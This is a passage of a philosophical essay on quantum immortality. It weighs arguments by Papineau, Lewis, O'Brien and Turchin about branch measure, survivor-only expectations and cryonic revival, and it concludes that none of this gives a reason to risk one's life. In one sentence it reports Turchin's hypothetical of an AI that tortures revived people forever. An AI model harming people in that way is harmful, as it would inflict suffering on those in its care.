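Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, looks for a reason to prefer the survivors-only rule and finds none. He rejects the idea that only experiences have value, because a man can reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after he dies, and because if outcomes without experience didn't count, people in a single world should ignore the risk of death too. He also denies that Marta's chance of survival is 100% just because her successor will be certain of having survived. The successor knows the result and Marta doesn't, so she has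 no reason to be equally certain in advance. Someone could also defend the rule by claiming that branches exist only where a mind observes them, but most versions of many-worlds don't include that claim.

In *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability*, Baxter (2026) makes the point about certainty more precise. If *p* is the measure of the branches in which Marta survives, the probability that she survives is *p*. The probability that she survives, given that she survives, is *p*/*p* = 1, however small *p* is. Similarly, if a hospital surveyed its heart patients a year after treatment, everyone who answered would be alive, but a new patient could learn nothing about the danger from this. Baxter adds that the physics doesn't determine how a person should value the two outcomes.

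Lewis would answer that an expectation must be of something, and that a branch where we are dead contains nothing to expect. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a philosophy blog post, suggests that people can also have negative expectations, meaning that they don't expect any further experiences. The post points out that if many-worlds is true, we are immortal in some branches but "also die a lot", which Lewis's argument leaves out.

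Timing causes another problem. If even a short time passes between the branching and the death, then during that time several Martas don't yet know which branch they are in. Each should think she is probably in one of the common branches, where the heart attack kills her. With a heart attack, this period might last for hours.

Measure also helps to explain why an endless series of survivors need not amount to an endless life in the sense that matters. Suppose Marta reaches 100 and has an even chance of surviving each year after that. Some branch contains her at 200 and another at 2,000. But if each further year counts in proportion to its measure, all of them together add up to

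½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 year.

On this way of counting, the branches in which she is extremely old are real, but nearly all of her experience falls within an ordinary lifetime. This also fits the fact that people find themselves at ordinary ages, which would be very surprising if each moment of an endless life counted equally.

Turchin suggests that forgetting could offset the decline in measure. Suppose two women in a big universe differ only in that one remembers a green childhood cup and the other a yellow one. If dementia makes both forget the cup, their minds become identical, and he argues that the resulting person has twice the measure. Losing 1,000 bits of memory would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to offset 1,000 events that each carry a 50% chance of death. He admits that this leads to absurd results, since people could then increase their measure by forgetting as much as possible. He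 is also unsure whether the argument works for quantum branches. Even if it does, the extra measure belongs to a simpler mind that contains less and less of Marta.

### What it costs to reject the argument

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) argues that "austere" Everettians, such as Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll, can't easily dismiss the idea. They like the many-worlds theory because it needs little beyond the quantum state. O'Brien considers only instant deaths, such as those caused by vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in space itself that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everyone before they could see it coming.

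One difficulty concerns what a survivor may conclude. Papineau holds that if physicists discovered that vacuum decay should have destroyed the Earth many times over, our survival would not be evidence for many-worlds, because the theory guarantees that somebody survives but doesn't make it any more likely that the survivor is me. O'Brien notes that the philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning against the popular view that the laws of physics suit life because there are many universes and we could only find ourselves in a suitable one. Papineau, Wallace and Carroll have all shown some sympathy for that view. O'Brien also thinks that "the survivor is me" adds information only if there is a fact about who I am beyond my mind and body. Carroll and Wallace don't want such facts, and Carroll cites Parfit with approval.

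The other problem concerns decisions about the future. Carroll says that sudden death is bad for the versions of a person who die, and that the good fortune of other versions doesn't compensate them. O'Brien replies that what will happen and what a person's successors will experience are two different questions. The Born rule answers the first, and branches without successors are irrelevant to the second. An Everettian who insists that a rational person must care about every branch has to add a rule about values that physics doesn't supply. Wallace has conceded that he has no conclusive argument here. O'Brien concludes that there may be no objective answer.

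He then imagines a society whose best physics implies that its power stations should have been setting off vacuum decay continually for decades. Everyone alive remembers only safety. He expects their terror to fade and most of them to accept quantum immortality, which he takes as a sign that it is the easier view to live with. He anticipates the objection that these people are biased. Their calm still seems weak evidence, because only survivors can be calm, and they would be equally calm if they had simply been lucky.

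The first drawback O'Brien raises is real for anyone who explains the laws of physics by many universes. The second seems smaller, because an Everettian already needs some rule for how a branch's measure affects what to expect and how much to care, and applying that rule to every branch is simpler than making an exception for the branches where one dies. It is also not an extravagant claim about values to say that Marta has reason to care about losing the rest of her life.

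### Whether revival would dominate the surviving branches

Turchin thinks that technology changes Lewis's corollary. In the distant future, the branches that contain Marta will mostly be those where she survived in the least unlikely way, and an endless run of narrow escapes is extremely unlikely. He gives an example in which cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working and the chance of living to 2100 without it is one in a million. In a billion branches of equal measure, the figures would be:

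| How Marta reaches 2100 | Branches | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Revival after cryonics | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Natural survival | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| She does not reach it | 998,999,000 | none |

If Marta considered only the survivors, she would expect to wake up in a revival clinic rather than as a very old, very frail woman. Turchin concludes that if multiverse immortality has a 50% chance of being true, her chance of a successful revival rises from 0.1% to about 50%. He suggests that rebuilding people from digital records might supply even more of the survivors, because it doesn't require anyone to sign up in advance.

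The comparison between the first two rows is sound if his figures are. The jump from 0.1% to 50% comes entirely from leaving out the third row, a step that Papineau and others reject. If expectation follows measure, signing up gives Marta a 0.1% chance of revival, whether or not the many-worlds interpretation is true.

Accepting the step doesn't guarantee that the survivors are treated well. Turchin warns that an AI that tortured people forever could be one of the likeliest ways for a human being to last almost forever, however rare such AIs are overall. In the earlier preservation example, one revival in forty was a trap. With traps of 50,000 years of depression, the average revival was worth 975 − 1,250 = −275 years, and that average is still negative if Marta ignores the branches where she stays dead. But death is then no longer the alternative to revival, so she would have to compare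 −275 with whatever her natural survivors go through. If Lewis is right about them, a poor revival might still be better.

Turchin's claim that refusing revival backfires and his plan to rescue people from agony by copying them rely on similar reasoning, so both are much weaker if measure is the right guide.

### No reason to risk one's life

None of this gives anyone a reason to risk their life. Many-worlds may be false, and most physicists don't accept it. If it is true, the branches in which a person dies are as real as the others, and after a dangerous choice those branches may have almost all of the measure. The versions of Marta who die in them lose everything they would have gone on to do. Lewis, who accepted the survival argument for the sake of discussion, thought it should make people "shake in their shoes", because it implies that they will survive but not that they will stay healthy.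 Turchin, who takes quantum immortality more seriously than nearly anyone, says that it is never an argument for suicide and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help.

The loss to other people doesn't depend on any of the disputed steps. Turchin imagines a mother who needs money for her child's medical treatment and accepts a gamble that pays for it in one branch out of ten and kills her in the other nine. Even if she could expect to experience only the branch where she wins, the child in each of the other nine would have neither the treatment nor a mother. Likewise, Marta's daughter has to live without her in every branch where Marta dies, whatever Marta might go on to experience elsewhere.
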